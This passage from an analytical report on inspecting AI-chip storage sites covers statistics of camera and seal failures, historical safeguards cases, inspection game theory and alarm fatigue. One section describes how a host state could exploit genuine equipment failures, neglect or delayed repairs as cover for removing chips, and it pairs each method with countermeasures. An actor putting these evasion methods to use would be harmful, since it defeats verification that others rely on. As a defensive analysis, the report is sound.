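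Many failures are never explained. In the US nuclear data, the cause is unknown for about 438 independent failures but for only two common-cause events. Wishart and colleagues think that analysts may have spent more time on the common-cause events or had fuller descriptions of them. An inspectorate should therefore expect some single camera failures to stay unexplained, and "no cause found" has a likelihood ratio not far above 1.

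The 1 in 21 million figure also applies only to two cameras chosen in advance. Each site has 190 possible pairs, so the network has 5,700 same-site pairs. Somewhere in the network, two cameras at the same site will fail independently on the same day about once in ten years. Counting pairs at different sites as well, this will happen about three times a year.

### Clusters across many sites

An inspectorate that compares all 30 sites will often see accidental failures that look like tampering. A site that averages 1.6 camera system failures a year has only a 2.4 percent chance of five or more in a given year, but the chance that at least one of the 30 sites will have that many by accident alone is 51 percent. If the inspectorate also counts seal alarms, power cuts and data losses, and each count has a similar chance of looking alarming, the chance of at least one false warning a year rises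 to about 94 percent.

Green and colleagues show the same effect with dates. If 1,000 events happen at random over a year, the chance that at least one day has eight or more is above 93 percent, although the chance for any particular day is below 1 percent. Anyone who first finds the worst day and then calculates how unlikely it was will therefore usually get a very low probability, even when the events are random.

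The inspectorate can raise its threshold to allow for the number of sites. If it reacts only to seven or more failures at one site, it will get a false warning from the whole network about once in 25 years, but it will also miss more cheating. A host that staged three outages in a year would reach five failures almost half the time, but seven only 8 percent of the time. A better approach is to treat five failures as a reason to watch the site and then count afresh. If the site has five or more again the following year, the inspectorate can correctly use 2.4 percent as the chance of that happening by accident, because it chose the site before it saw the new data.

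In Bayes' rule, the number of sites affects the result through the starting odds. Suppose that once in ten years, one of the 30 hosts stages three outages within a year. The chance of this happening at any given site in any given year is then 1 in 300. Exactly five failures are about 15 times more probable in a year with tampering than in one without, so seeing five raises the probability of tampering from 0.3 percent to about 5 percent. That is high enough to justify a closer look but far too low to support an accusation.

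These figures assume that every site has the same underlying failure rate, but real sites will differ. In the case of Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse convicted of murder in 2003, an expert put the chance of so many deaths on her shifts at 1 in 342 million. Statisticians later argued that it could have been as high as 1 in 25. She was acquitted in 2010. Green and colleagues cite evidence that she was more conscientious than many colleagues. A nurse who checks patients more often discovers more of the deaths, so more are recorded during her shifts. A host whose staff report every brief camera fault could likewise look worse than one whose staff report nothing.

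Other hospital clusters had a shared innocent cause that took an expert to find. When deaths rose on an English ward for newborn babies, a specialist recognised the date of the rise as the day the hospital changed its milk formula supplier. Someone investigating a bad year at a chip site should find out when the failures began and what else changed then, such as the camera software, the battery supplier or the cleaning contractor.

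Investigators can also create a cluster by how they classify events. In an invented example from Green and colleagues, the number of deaths on a ward doubles for reasons unrelated to a new nurse. Fair investigators would call 10 percent of the deaths suspicious in both years and find that suspicious deaths doubled. Investigators who suspect the nurse call 5 percent suspicious before she arrives and 15 percent after, and find a sixfold increase. Hiding the host's identity from whoever decides whether a brief signal counts as a seal alarm would help prevent this bias, as blinding does in laboratory tests.

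A cluster can still be a good reason to investigate. The English doctor Harold Shipman first attracted attention because unusually many of his patients died, but the court that found him guilty of 15 murders in 2000 relied on other evidence, including altered medical records and wills. A chip inspectorate can follow up even more effectively, by opening the crates and testing the chips. If all the chips are there, somebody may still have staged the outages, but not to hide missing chips, which would be the most worrying reason.

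### The outages of November 2026

A recent run of computer failures in the United States shows how hard it is to judge a cluster of failures from outside. On 11 November 2026, a fault disrupted Microsoft's email and workplace tools around the world. Two days later, a network malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration halted flights nationwide for over four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. Problems followed at United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase on 16 November, and at Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) on 17 November. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), describes conspiracy theories spreading on social media.

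The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. That alone would be weak reassurance unless someone had looked for such evidence, but several companies also named separate technical causes. Microsoft found a "latent defect" in a network fix it had begun to install in the summer, JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. In early December, *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (Goldstein, 2026) still treated the outages as something other than attacks.

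Nobody can calculate how unlikely the cluster was, because nobody had drawn up a list of organisations beforehand. Thousands of companies and agencies are big enough for their failures to make the news, and people noticed a pattern only after several had failed. An inspectorate does have a fixed list of sites and cameras, so it can at least work out how often a similar cluster would occur by chance.

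Some of the outages may still have been indirectly connected. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said the NSA's systems failed to restart after the agency patched a security flaw in the programming language PHP. AI tools had helped find flaws in PHP, and organisations everywhere were hurrying to fix them. An urgent patch for the cameras at chip sites could cause similar outages, so the inspectorate should check the date of its latest patch before it investigates whether the hosts conspired.

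A real attack came to light in the same month. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report, citing an anonymous source, that somebody had breached an unclassified CIA system. An innocent explanation for most of the events in a cluster may not explain all of them, so a chip inspectorate should still examine each outage separately after a bad patch.

### Who chooses the starting odds

The most serious objection to using Bayes' rule at chip sites is political. The rule requires a starting estimate of how often hosts cheat, and an estimate for a particular host is close to an accusation. If the inspectorate used a higher estimate for one state than for another, the first would complain of discrimination, but using the same estimate for all would ignore well-known facts, such as whether a state has cheated before. Either way, the host could blame an unwelcome result on the starting estimate, and the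 table above suggests it would often be right.

The IAEA has found that assessing states individually is sensitive. Under its "State-level concept", it considers a state's nuclear activities as a whole instead of judging each facility separately. In 2014, after a series of consultations with its members, it had to give its Board of Governors a further document clarifying the idea. A chip inspectorate that published its estimate of each member's honesty would surely meet more resistance.

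Even colleagues disagree about such estimates. *Additional research for Plan A*, which accompanies a scenario for governing AI, says that many members of the team behind it had different intuitions about covert AI projects and that they remain substantially uncertain. Rival governments are unlikely to agree more closely.

One reply is that the inspectorate can publish only the likelihood ratio and let each government supply its own starting odds. In the example, it would report that a same-day seal alarm and an open dock are together about 1,500 times more probable under tampering than under accident. It could add that this makes tampering the more likely explanation for anyone who expects more than one staged outage in 31 years. A government that trusts the host and one that doesn't could both accept that statement and draw their own conclusions from it.

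Forensic scientists already divide the work in this way. Green and colleagues accept that starting odds may reasonably vary from one adjudicator to another. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (2025) calls the likelihood-ratio framework the logically correct way to interpret evidence. The standard it explains, ISO's *Forensic sciences* (2025), covers opinions based directly on human judgement as well as those based on a statistical model. Where an inspectorate has no failure statistics, it could therefore still follow the standard, as long as it makes clear which ratios are judgements.

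The reply is good, but it removes less of the politics than it seems to, because a host that can no longer dispute the starting odds will instead dispute the chance that tampering would set off an alarm. The inspectorate can measure the failure rates behind the 0.7 percent chance of an accidental alarm, but the 50 percent chance that tampering would set one off is a guess about how a cheat behaves. If the true figure is 10 percent, the final probability of tampering falls from 75 to 38 percent.

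Experiments can at least narrow this dispute. The inspectorate could hire people to remove dummy crates from a test hall and record how often they set off a seal, much as it would test cameras to learn how often the cameras break. According to the guide to the forensic standard, methods should be tested under the conditions of real cases, and these trials would come fairly close. But they would measure how well the hired testers avoid the seals, and a state with years to prepare might do better.

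## How a host can use ordinary failures as cover

The host can influence the rate of accidental failures because it runs the mains supply and the air conditioning, decides when to fix the roof, and controls how soon a technician gets a visa. The calculations so far treated this rate as steady and independent of the host, so that the inspectorate only had to measure it. But the rate of 1.6 camera system failures a year at the example site depends partly on what the host does.

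Specialists in game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, separate inspection from quality control and the prevention of random accidents because only inspection involves an adversary who acts strategically (Avenhaus and Krieger, *Inspection Games over Time*, 2020). A power supply that wears out at a chip storage site is a random accident, but the host may also be acting strategically.

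### A failure rate the host can change

A host can create cover for tampering by neglecting the site, without sabotaging anything. If it lets the hall run hot and damp and never replaces a transformer that supplies unstable voltage, the cameras will fail more often, and each failure will be a genuine equipment fault. A laboratory that examines a dead power supply will correctly find that heat destroyed it. A poor or badly run company may neglect its site in the same way without meaning to hide anything, so the building's condition is weak evidence of intent.

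Slow visas for repair technicians also increase the time that cameras are out of order. If a site has 1.6 failures a year and each takes three days to repair, its camera systems are down for about 115 hours a year. If each repair takes three weeks, the total rises to about 800 hours, although the number of failures hasn't changed. The inspectorate should therefore record hours of downtime as well as failures, and note how many of those hours it spent waiting for the host.

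A patient host can wait for a real failure and remove a crate during it, without causing or prolonging the failure. At 1.6 failures a year, one occurs about every seven and a half months. The failure count stays as expected. Investigators who examine the camera will correctly conclude that it failed by accident, but they won't learn from this what happened in the hall afterwards.

A host that waits for a camera to fail on its own can't choose which camera fails or when, and it needs people ready to act at short notice. It also has to notice the failure before the inspectorate's technicians arrive, so the cameras should give no outward sign when they stop.

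Sabotage has been mistaken for ordinary equipment failure before. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) describes how the Stuxnet computer worm made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant malfunction for more than a year. The Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or domestic sabotage, and European security researchers eventually found the worm. In that case outsiders deceived the host, but a host could deceive an inspectorate in the same way.

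### One staged outage a year

Suppose the host of the example site stages one outage every year on top of the average of 1.6 accidental failures. The inspectorate will investigate if the total is so high that accidents alone would produce it less than 5 percent of the time. Using the bell curve as an approximation, the chance of crossing that threshold is about even after roughly four years and a few months. The number of staged outages grows in proportion to time, while the random variation in accidental failures grows only with the square root of time, so the excess eventually becomes detectable.

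The bell curve is only a rough approximation for counts this small, and the exact figures are worse for the inspectorate. Over four years an honest site has 6.4 failures on average. It has 11 or more about 6 percent of the time and 12 or more about 3 percent of the time, so the threshold has to be 12. The cheating host stages four outages, so it has a 31 percent chance of reaching the threshold, which would take at least eight accidental failures as well.

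| Years of counting | Average failures at an honest site | Failures needed to cross the 5 percent threshold | Chance that the cheating host crosses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 5 | 8 percent |
| 2 | 3.2 | 7 | 22 percent |
| 4 | 6.4 | 12 | 31 percent |
| 6 | 9.6 | 16 | 49 percent |
| 8 | 12.8 | 20 | 63 percent |

So it takes about six years to reach an even chance. If the host removed one crate during each outage, it would have 480 accelerators by then. Many would be near the end of their working lives, but the host would already have used them.

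Neglect makes the wait even longer, because the wait grows in proportion to the accidental failure rate. If the equipment decays until it fails 3.2 times a year by itself, the quick estimate of the wait rises from a little over four years to almost nine. A host that only exploits real failures would cross the threshold only by chance.

A host can also inflate the baseline by staging outages from the first year. If the inspectorate calculates the site's normal rate from that site's history alone, the "normal" rate will be 2.6. Using the average of all 30 sites avoids this, but the host can then reply, perhaps truthfully, that its hall is hotter or its grid weaker than the others. Comparing the hall only with equally hot ones would excuse a host that overheats it on purpose. A better solution is to write limits for temperature, humidity and voltage into the agreement and hold the host responsible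 for staying within them, regardless of why it fails to.

### Failing cameras in Karachi

In 1980 and 1981 the IAEA had trouble with its cameras at Pakistan's only nuclear power plant, a small Canadian-built reactor on the coast near Karachi. Canada had stopped supplying fuel, spare parts and technical help after December 1976 because Pakistan wouldn't accept inspections of its whole nuclear programme (Mian, 2000, *Some issues associated with Pakistan's Karachi Nuclear Power Plant (KANUPP)*). By 1980 Pakistan was making its own fuel.

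This removed the inspectors' most important check. While all the fuel came from Canada, the IAEA knew how much there was and could count it. Once Pakistan had a fuel plant that inspectors couldn't visit, it could in principle put undeclared fuel into the reactor, remove it and extract plutonium for weapons, and the count of declared fuel would still be correct. This was easier because operators could refuel the reactor while it was running. The IAEA suddenly depended much more on its cameras.

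These were adapted 8 mm film cameras in sealed boxes that photographed the spent fuel pond every eight to ten minutes. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *On the trail of the A-Bomb makers; Antinuclear battle nears climax*, Pakistan let the agency treat them with silica gel, a drying agent, to stop them breaking down in the heat and humidity. It also accepted some extra cameras and more frequent inspections. But in October 1981 it reportedly refused to let inspectors move two cameras or install automatic counters for the fuel bundles. Pakistan objected that extra surveillance would disturb normal work around the fuelling machine, and that film taken out of the country might reveal industrial secrets. Privately, its officials asked why the agency was singling them out when India also made its own fuel.

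By then the failures had become part of a wider suspicion. Spector (1984), in *Nuclear Proliferation Today*, cites reports from late September 1981 that US officials were looking into "anomalies", including a high failure rate of surveillance equipment and problems in accounting for spent fuel. Sigvard Eklund, the head of the IAEA, also warned his Board of Governors. The Christian Science Monitor dates the warning to 17 September and reports that he named no country, although everyone present knew which one he meant. Spector places it in October and describes it as a finding that the IAEA could no longer certify that nobody had diverted fuel from the Karachi reactor, the first finding of its kind in the agency's history. *Diversion of nuclear fuel for arms may go undetected, U.S. admits* (Ruby, 1981) reports that in December Richard Kennedy, a senior US official, told senators that the agency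 would be able to detect a diversion in Pakistan only after it had new cameras and more frequent visits.

Pakistan accepted most of the new equipment in November 1982, and in March 1983 the IAEA considered the safeguards adequate again, but that didn't settle what had happened in the meantime. Spector thought Pakistan might have removed fuel between September 1980 and early 1983, though he had no proof. He doubted that the fuel could have contained more than one or two weapons' worth of plutonium, because the fuel plant had reportedly produced very little and the reactor had run only intermittently. Mian's figures support the point about the reactor, which was available to produce only 6.2 percent of its possible output in 1980, 17.5 percent in 1981 and 6.5 percent in 1982.

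Humidity is a good explanation for broken film cameras, and Pakistan's acceptance of the silica gel counts slightly in its favour. Its refusal of the camera changes looks worse, but an innocent government that resented unequal treatment might also have refused them. Eklund avoided the question of motive. He reported that the agency could no longer carry out verification, which was true whether the cause was humidity, politics or theft. This put pressure on Pakistan to accept better equipment, though it took about a year and a half to work.

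A chip inspectorate could recount its fixed stock instead, but the IAEA could never count fuel that Pakistan hadn't declared.

### Covered lenses in Iraq and silent stations in Russia

In Iraq in November 1997, the suspected interference was much cruder. The United Nations Special Commission, which was responsible for eliminating Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes, had cameras in factories whose machines could be put to civilian or military use. At the end of October, Iraq told the commission's American inspectors to leave, and inspections broke down. On 5 November Richard Butler, the commission's head, complained to the Security Council that Iraq had moved machines out of the cameras' view and that somebody appeared to have tampered with the cameras by covering lenses and turning off the lights. Iraq replied that it had moved equipment to protect it from an American attack.

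Wear and tear can't explain a covered camera lens. Darkness is weaker evidence of tampering, because a factory usually turns off its lights when it stops work. Iraq's reason for moving the machines was also somewhat plausible, since the United States and Britain did bomb the country a year later. But all of this happened just when inspectors had lost access, and together the signs made a good case for deliberate interference.

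They were much weaker evidence of hidden weapons. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and found no credible sign that it had resumed making them. A chip host might likewise cover a camera to hide a military visitor or a dispute with its workforce, so even proof of tampering wouldn't prove that chips were missing.

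The Russian case is harder to judge. On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five employees of the state nuclear company and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. On 10 August, monitoring stations at Dubna and Kirov stopped sending data to the organisation in Vienna that watches for nuclear tests. Two more, in Siberia and the Russian Far East, did the same on 13 August. These stations collect radioactive particles from the air, so their data might have helped foreign experts work out what had exploded.

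The Russian operators reported communication and network problems. A deputy foreign minister also pointed out that sending the data was voluntary. That was a fair legal point, because the nuclear test ban treaty had not entered into force, but it was odd to add it to a technical explanation. By about 20 August, Dubna and Kirov were working again and had begun to send the data they had stored.

It is suspicious that four stations stopped transmitting within days of an embarrassing accident, but stations that share a network can also fail together for innocent reasons. No public evidence has settled which happened. Russia would not have needed to damage any equipment to hide something, because its own people operated the stations and could stop transmitting. Whatever the cause, the delay was of some use to Russia, because foreign governments lacked the data in the days when they were most curious.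 Those governments could still look for the same particles at stations in other countries, but they would have no substitute measurement if a link from a chip storage hall went down.

### Why it helps to announce the response in advance

In all three cases, outsiders had to decide what to do before they knew what had happened. Game theorists have studied how the way outsiders make such decisions affects the temptation to cheat.

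Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, present inspection as an extension of ordinary statistical testing, in which the inspected party can respond to the test. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, works through a simple arms control version. A state loses an amount b if inspectors catch it cheating and gains d if they don't, while an honest state neither gains nor loses. If the inspectors never raise false alarms, the state will comply as long as

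probability of missing a violation < b ÷ (b + d)

To deter cheating, inspectors need to catch more than half of all violations if the gain from successful cheating equals the loss from detection. If the gain is three times the loss, they need to catch more than three quarters.

False alarms change this result. Avenhaus assumes that each one costs both sides something, and that the inspectorate can choose whether to check at all. If the state were certain to be honest, checks would produce nothing but false alarms, so the inspectorate would do better to stop checking. But then the state would do better to cheat. The only stable outcome is one in which the state cheats some of the time, with a probability given by

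1 ÷ probability of cheating = 1 + (value of catching a violation ÷ cost of a false alarm) × (detection probability ÷ false alarm probability)

Suppose the inspectorate gains ten times as much from catching a violation as it loses from a false alarm, and inspectors detect half of all violations. The state then cheats about 1 percent of the time if the false alarm probability is 5 percent, and almost 4 percent of the time if it is 20 percent. The false alarm probability is fixed in this model, but a chip host could raise it by neglecting the hall, making the inspectorate less willing to check.

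In the model, the inspectorate can remedy this by committing to always check and credibly announcing in advance how readily it will raise an alarm. The state's best response is then to comply. The inspectorate has to accept some false alarms, because a test that never raised one would miss too many violations. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, also find that, under reasonable assumptions, a state will comply if inspectors tell it their procedures beforehand. A chip inspectorate could announce that it will recount the affected crates after every gap in the record, but it would have to do so even when it was short of staff and trusted the host.

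In the same model, each false alarm makes honesty a little less worthwhile, which is a practical reason to treat honest hosts gently. Suppose a false alarm hurt the host almost as much as a detected violation, honest hosts faced false alarms half the time, and successful cheating helped the host as much as detection hurt it. Inspectors would then have to catch about three quarters of violations to deter cheating, instead of half.

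Avenhaus and Krieger (2011), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, model an operator who gains more the longer a violation goes unnoticed. The operator faces two surprise inspections during the year and a complete inventory at the end that finds every violation. If each surprise inspection misses half of violations and false alarms do no harm, the operator complies as long as the penalty is at least half the value of a full undetected year. If the inspections miss nothing, a third is enough. They also note that once inspectors have cleared up a false alarm, they know nothing illegal had happened up to that point. A recount at a chip site could establish the same thing, but only if inspectors can tell real chips from good replicas.

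Research on cartels offers a way to respond without deciding who is guilty. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, consider firms that have agreed to limit production to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not what its rivals produce, so a low price may mean that somebody has cheated or only that demand was weak. The firms can sustain the agreement by starting a price war of limited length whenever the price falls below a set level. In the model, no firm cheats, and weak demand triggers every price war. The firms must still carry out each price war, because cheating would be profitable if they accepted weak demand as an excuse.

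An automatic recount would work in much the same way, without an accusation. Unlike a price war, it would also find any missing chips. But a host can cause a power cut, while a single firm can't cause a recession. The threat of future price wars also restrains only firms that expect to stay in business together, and a host that plans to take what it needs and leave the agreement has little reason to care about future recounts.

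Baliga and colleagues model cyberattacks in which one or more potential attackers weigh the benefit of attacking against the risk of retaliation, and a defender with unreliable information wants to retaliate only against the guilty. In their model, reducing false alarms never weakens deterrence, because each remaining alarm is stronger evidence of guilt and the defender is readier to act on it. The reverse is a problem for a chip inspectorate, because a host that lets its cameras decay makes every alarm less convincing, including those caused by its own tampering.

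Better evidence can lead to more attacks. In one of their examples, an alarm follows three quarters of attacks but also goes off a quarter of the time when nobody has attacked. The attacker attacks a quarter of the time. When the defender learns to recognise an unmistakable trace left by a quarter of attacks, the attacker starts attacking a third of the time. This is because the defender now treats an alarm without the trace as probably false and retaliates less often after one. The same could happen once a laboratory becomes good at spotting forged seals. If inspectors came to expect a forged seal in every real case of cheating, a host could remove chips during an ordinary camera failure with less fear of the consequences.

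Committing to a plan in advance also helps the defender. In the model, it makes all attackers attack less often, or at least no more often. The plan shouldn't be harsher after every signal, because if deterrence works, an ambiguous alarm is even more likely to be false. It may be best to respond to such an alarm more mildly than without a commitment. This fits an agreement under which every gap leads to a recount and only strong evidence leads to sanctions.

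One objection to recounts is the result that giving a defender a milder weapon can weaken deterrence, because an unsure defender will use it in cases where it would otherwise have responded more harshly. But a recount may also remove much of the uncertainty by showing that a crate is missing. The objection would hold if missing chips only ever led to another recount.

The model also covers cases with several suspects. When one of them becomes more aggressive, the others look less guilty and can take more risks. At a chip site, the suspects in a theft might include the host state, a dishonest employee and a foreign intelligence service. A host in a region with a lot of sabotage therefore has better cover than a host in a region with little, even if both behave the same way.

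### Making failures useless to a cheat

The inspectorate often can't prove intent, but it can try to ensure that a host gains nothing from a failure, whatever the cause. The simplest step is for the inspectorate to provide its own power supply. Batteries in a sealed cabinet, with enough charge for several days, would keep the monitoring equipment running through most power cuts, so a host would gain very little by switching off the mains. A sealed and cooled housing would protect a camera from the climate in the hall. This equipment would cost the inspectorate more, but it would leave fewer failures to investigate.

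The host could still delay technicians, because it would control road access, entry to the site and visas. The agreement could therefore ensure that the host gains nothing from delay. If technicians can't reach a broken camera within, say, five days, inspectors would count the chips in a larger part of the hall when they arrive. A host with a genuine reason for the delay, such as a flood, would face the same larger count but wouldn't be accused of anything.

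A host that waits for a real monitoring failure still has to get the chips out of the building. The inspectorate could agree with the host that nothing leaves the hall until monitoring resumes, and fit the doors with separate cameras and electronic seals that have their own batteries. Somebody could still carry single accelerators out in a rucksack through a staff entrance, unless the inspectorate watches that entrance too.

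Recounting the chips after every gap in camera coverage would do the most to stop a host from using failures as cover, although the inspectorate would still have to decide how many chips to test each time. The host would know that if it took chips during a camera failure, inspectors would find an empty space or a crate of replicas within a few days. It could still deny taking the chips, but not that they were gone. With 48 camera system failures a year across the network, inspectors would have to do about four recounts a month, nearly all of them at sites where the host had done nothing wrong.

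A host could exploit that workload by causing a stream of short, harmless gaps until the inspectorate ran out of people, or until inspectors who had never found anything stopped looking carefully. To discourage this, the inspectorate could charge the host for recounts above a certain number.

Requiring a recount after every failure invites the most common complaint about automatic rules, that they punish honest hosts with poor infrastructure. A site with a weak grid, a damp climate and eight failures a year would have five times as many recounts as the average site. Every recount disrupts the host's work and exposes expensive chips to careless handling, and newspapers may report it as a sign of guilt. The host would ask, as Pakistan did, why the agency was singling it out. An inspectorate could answer that the same rule applies to everyone, but that would do little to reassure a host with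 frequent power cuts.

Equipment owned by the inspectorate would resolve much of this complaint, since a camera with its own battery and cooling depends far less on the local grid and climate. The inspectorate could also pay for recounts that find nothing missing, which would keep honesty worthwhile, as Avenhaus's model requires. If it paid for all of them, however, the host would have less reason to repair the roof. As a reasonable compromise, the inspectorate could pay for as many recounts a year as an average site needs. After that, the two sides could share the cost, and the host could ask for help with repairs or move the chips to a better building.

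Hosts in countries with failing grids would still face more inspections than hosts in Switzerland, which is somewhat unfair. But excusing them from recounts would be worse, because it would give a cheating host a good reason to let its infrastructure decay.

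## How routine alarms come to be ignored

If an inspectorate's analysts have seen so many harmless alarms that they no longer examine new ones properly, the host can benefit even from failures it did not cause. This can happen even when the analysts are hardworking and honest.

The example site has about one electronic seal failure a week, but at the rates assumed earlier, seal failures and false alarms at all 30 sites add up to about 65 events a week for headquarters to deal with. A proper check means comparing the seal's log with the camera pictures, the state-of-health data and the work the host has declared, which might take four hours. Checking every event this way would keep seven analysts busy full time. If each check took only 20 minutes, one analyst could do them all and have time left over.

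Suppose tampering sets off a seal alarm somewhere in the network once every ten years. There would then be about 34,000 innocent events for every real one, and an analyst responsible for a single site would wait 300 years on average to see a real event. The analyst soon learns, correctly, to expect an innocent cause. An analyst who closed every event in the network without reading it would be wrong about once a decade, and might not find out even then. Spending four hours on each event would nearly always lead to the same conclusion and would create a backlog.

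The expectation then changes how the analyst works. If flat batteries explain most seal failures, the analyst opens the battery record first, sees that the battery is 20 months old, and starts typing the explanation used in last week's case. The analyst checks the camera pictures last, if at all, and by then is only looking for anything that contradicts that explanation.

Experienced plant operators take similar shortcuts. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton and colleagues cite a 1972 study in which seven alarms came up at once. Skilled operators never seemed to use more than four of them, and often used only one. They followed the most probable explanation and checked selected readings. This is an efficient way to find accidental faults, but a host can exploit it by choosing a method of tampering that looks like a flat battery.

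### Three intruders at Y-12

Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, broke into the Y-12 nuclear site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They cut through the fences around the building that stores most of the United States' bomb-grade uranium, splashed blood on its walls and hammered on them. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes how the guards responded.

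The alarms worked, and the guards knew at once that several had gone off, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. An officer stationed inside the building, beside the place where the activists came in, checked the area with a movable camera that the rules didn't allow for this purpose. The activists were visible on camera, but the officer didn't notice them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance. The first officer to drive to the scene noticed the activists only when they walked up to the vehicle to surrender.

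The guards had some reason to suspect maintenance work. They told investigators that workers often turned up in the dark without warning. The plant confirmed that roofers and repair crews sometimes worked early in the morning, but said it had a process for approving such work.

The guards were also used to false alarms. Loretta Sanchez, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that held one of the hearings, put the number at hundreds a day (House Armed Services Committee, *Y-12 Intrusion*, 2013). Many came from animals. *Y-12 security breach 'obvious dereliction of duty'* (Huotari, 2012) reports that lawmakers heard the false alarms might have "numbed" the guards. The inspector general cites a senior security official who thought that false alarms and too many stopgap measures may have made the guards complacent. These opinions were formed after the event, and none of the accounts compares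 how the guards behaved that night with how they had responded when false alarms were rarer. The explanation is plausible, but poor communication and badly understood rules also contributed.

Broken cameras made the false alarms slower to check, because a guard has to go and look when a camera is not working. A fixed camera covering the area where the activists broke in had been out of service for about six months. If guards had to visit the scene of 200 alarms a day and each trip took ten minutes, the trips would take about 33 hours a day, more than one guard on duty around the clock could provide.

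The repairs were easy. Glenn Podonsky, the Energy Department's chief of independent inspections, told the U.S. House of Representatives in September 2012 that one of two dead cameras took 24 hours to fix and the other needed only a circuit breaker reset. Y-12's sister plant in Texas had classed its cameras as critical equipment, but Y-12 hadn't, so repairs there could wait. Y-12's routine tests also checked only that a device was sending a signal, so they missed a broken feature that would probably have revealed the intruders as soon as they entered the security zone.

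Managers could have known about most of this. They received a daily list of all degraded equipment, but nobody worked out what the outages meant together. Thomas D'Agostino, who headed the agency responsible for the site, told the House hearing that with too many indicators, "the real indicator gets lost in the noise". Meanwhile, the company that ran the plant had an "excellent" security rating, based on an evaluation it had drafted itself, and that rating contributed to an incentive fee of $51 million.

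Y-12 differs from a chip storage site in that its guards had to respond to live alarms within minutes and its owner wanted to keep intruders out. The 30 chip sites would also have only about nine seal events a day in total. But a chip inspectorate could easily repeat Y-12's maintenance failures, since it too would have a daily list of broken equipment and a limited repair budget.

### What experiments have found

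In the laboratory, people respond to an alarm more often when they think it is more reliable. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, had 138 students work on other tasks while alarms went off, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About 90 percent of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. The other 10 percent responded to all of the alarms or none.

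Matching is a poor strategy when true alarms are rare and serious. Someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones and responds to a quarter of them will miss three quarters of the true ones. At the chip sites, where one alarm in 34,000 is real, an analyst who matched perfectly would almost never check anything. The real effect would probably be smaller, because that rate is far below the 25 percent in the experiment and an analyst whose job is to check alarms has more at stake than a student volunteer.

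Hospitals provide evidence from real workplaces. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites a figure of about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care, and earlier findings that more than 80 percent of alarms require no action. As a result, staff become less sensitive to alarms and respond late or not at all, which researchers call alarm fatigue.

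For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues filmed 210 hours of 36 nurses caring for 40 patients in a children's hospital. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, only 13 percent in intensive care and 1 percent on an ordinary ward required action. The researchers then measured how long a nurse who was away from the patient took to check on them after a potentially critical alarm. They compared this time with the number of alarms requiring no action that the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

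| Alarms requiring no action in the previous two hours | Estimated response time, intensive care | Estimated response time, ward | Time by which nurses had responded to three quarters of alarms, ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes | 22.4 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes | 57.6 minutes |

The last column is the most worrying because it shows that nurses on the ward left a quarter of the alarms in the busiest group for almost an hour or longer. Their median response time for that group was 8.3 minutes, slightly shorter than the 9.8 minutes for the quietest group. An inspectorate that tracked only its median response time could miss the same problem, so it should also look at the alarms its analysts leave longest.

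The study was small, with 647 alarms in the comparison and only 85 of those in the busiest group. The researchers also couldn't adjust for the nurses' workload, and a nurse whose patient sets off 80 alarms in two hours may respond slowly because there is so much else to do. The nurses knew they were being filmed, and four said this made them respond faster.

A larger study by the same lead researcher covered 38 nurses, 100 children and 551 hours of video. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms required action, and the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes, according to *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms* in Becker's Hospital Review. Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that nurses with less than a year's experience and nurses early in their shifts were among the fastest to respond. This fits the idea that nurses gradually learn that most alarms are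 harmless, although new nurses might also be quicker because they are less sure of themselves.

Some staff disable or silence alarms rather than just responding slowly. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a review of the research, reports that more than half of nurses do this.

Analysts who review records have hours or days for each event and see nine events a day rather than 80 in two hours, so the number of alarms should trouble them less than it troubles nurses. But they have even more reason to expect to find nothing wrong, since real events are much rarer than in a hospital. They also seldom learn that they were wrong, whereas a nurse who ignores a true alarm usually finds out the same day. The hospital studies measure how quickly people respond, but the main danger at headquarters is that an analyst responds on time with a superficial check. The experiments are good evidence that unreliable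 alarms change people's behaviour, but they don't show how much less thorough an analyst would become.

### Where to set the threshold

An inspectorate can reduce the number of false alarms by making its equipment less sensitive. For example, it could ignore any seal signal that lasts less than a second. Whether this is wise depends on how much a check costs compared with a missed removal. If a check always finds the truth, it is worth doing when

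odds of tampering before the evidence × likelihood ratio > cost of a check ÷ cost of a miss

Suppose a check costs $250 in staff time, and a miss costs $2.5 million, the value of a crate of accelerators. A check is then worth making when the odds of tampering are above 1 to 10,000. With about 1,900 false alarms a year and one real alarm in ten years, the starting odds of tampering are about 1 to 19,000, so a signal is worth checking if its likelihood ratio is above 1.9.

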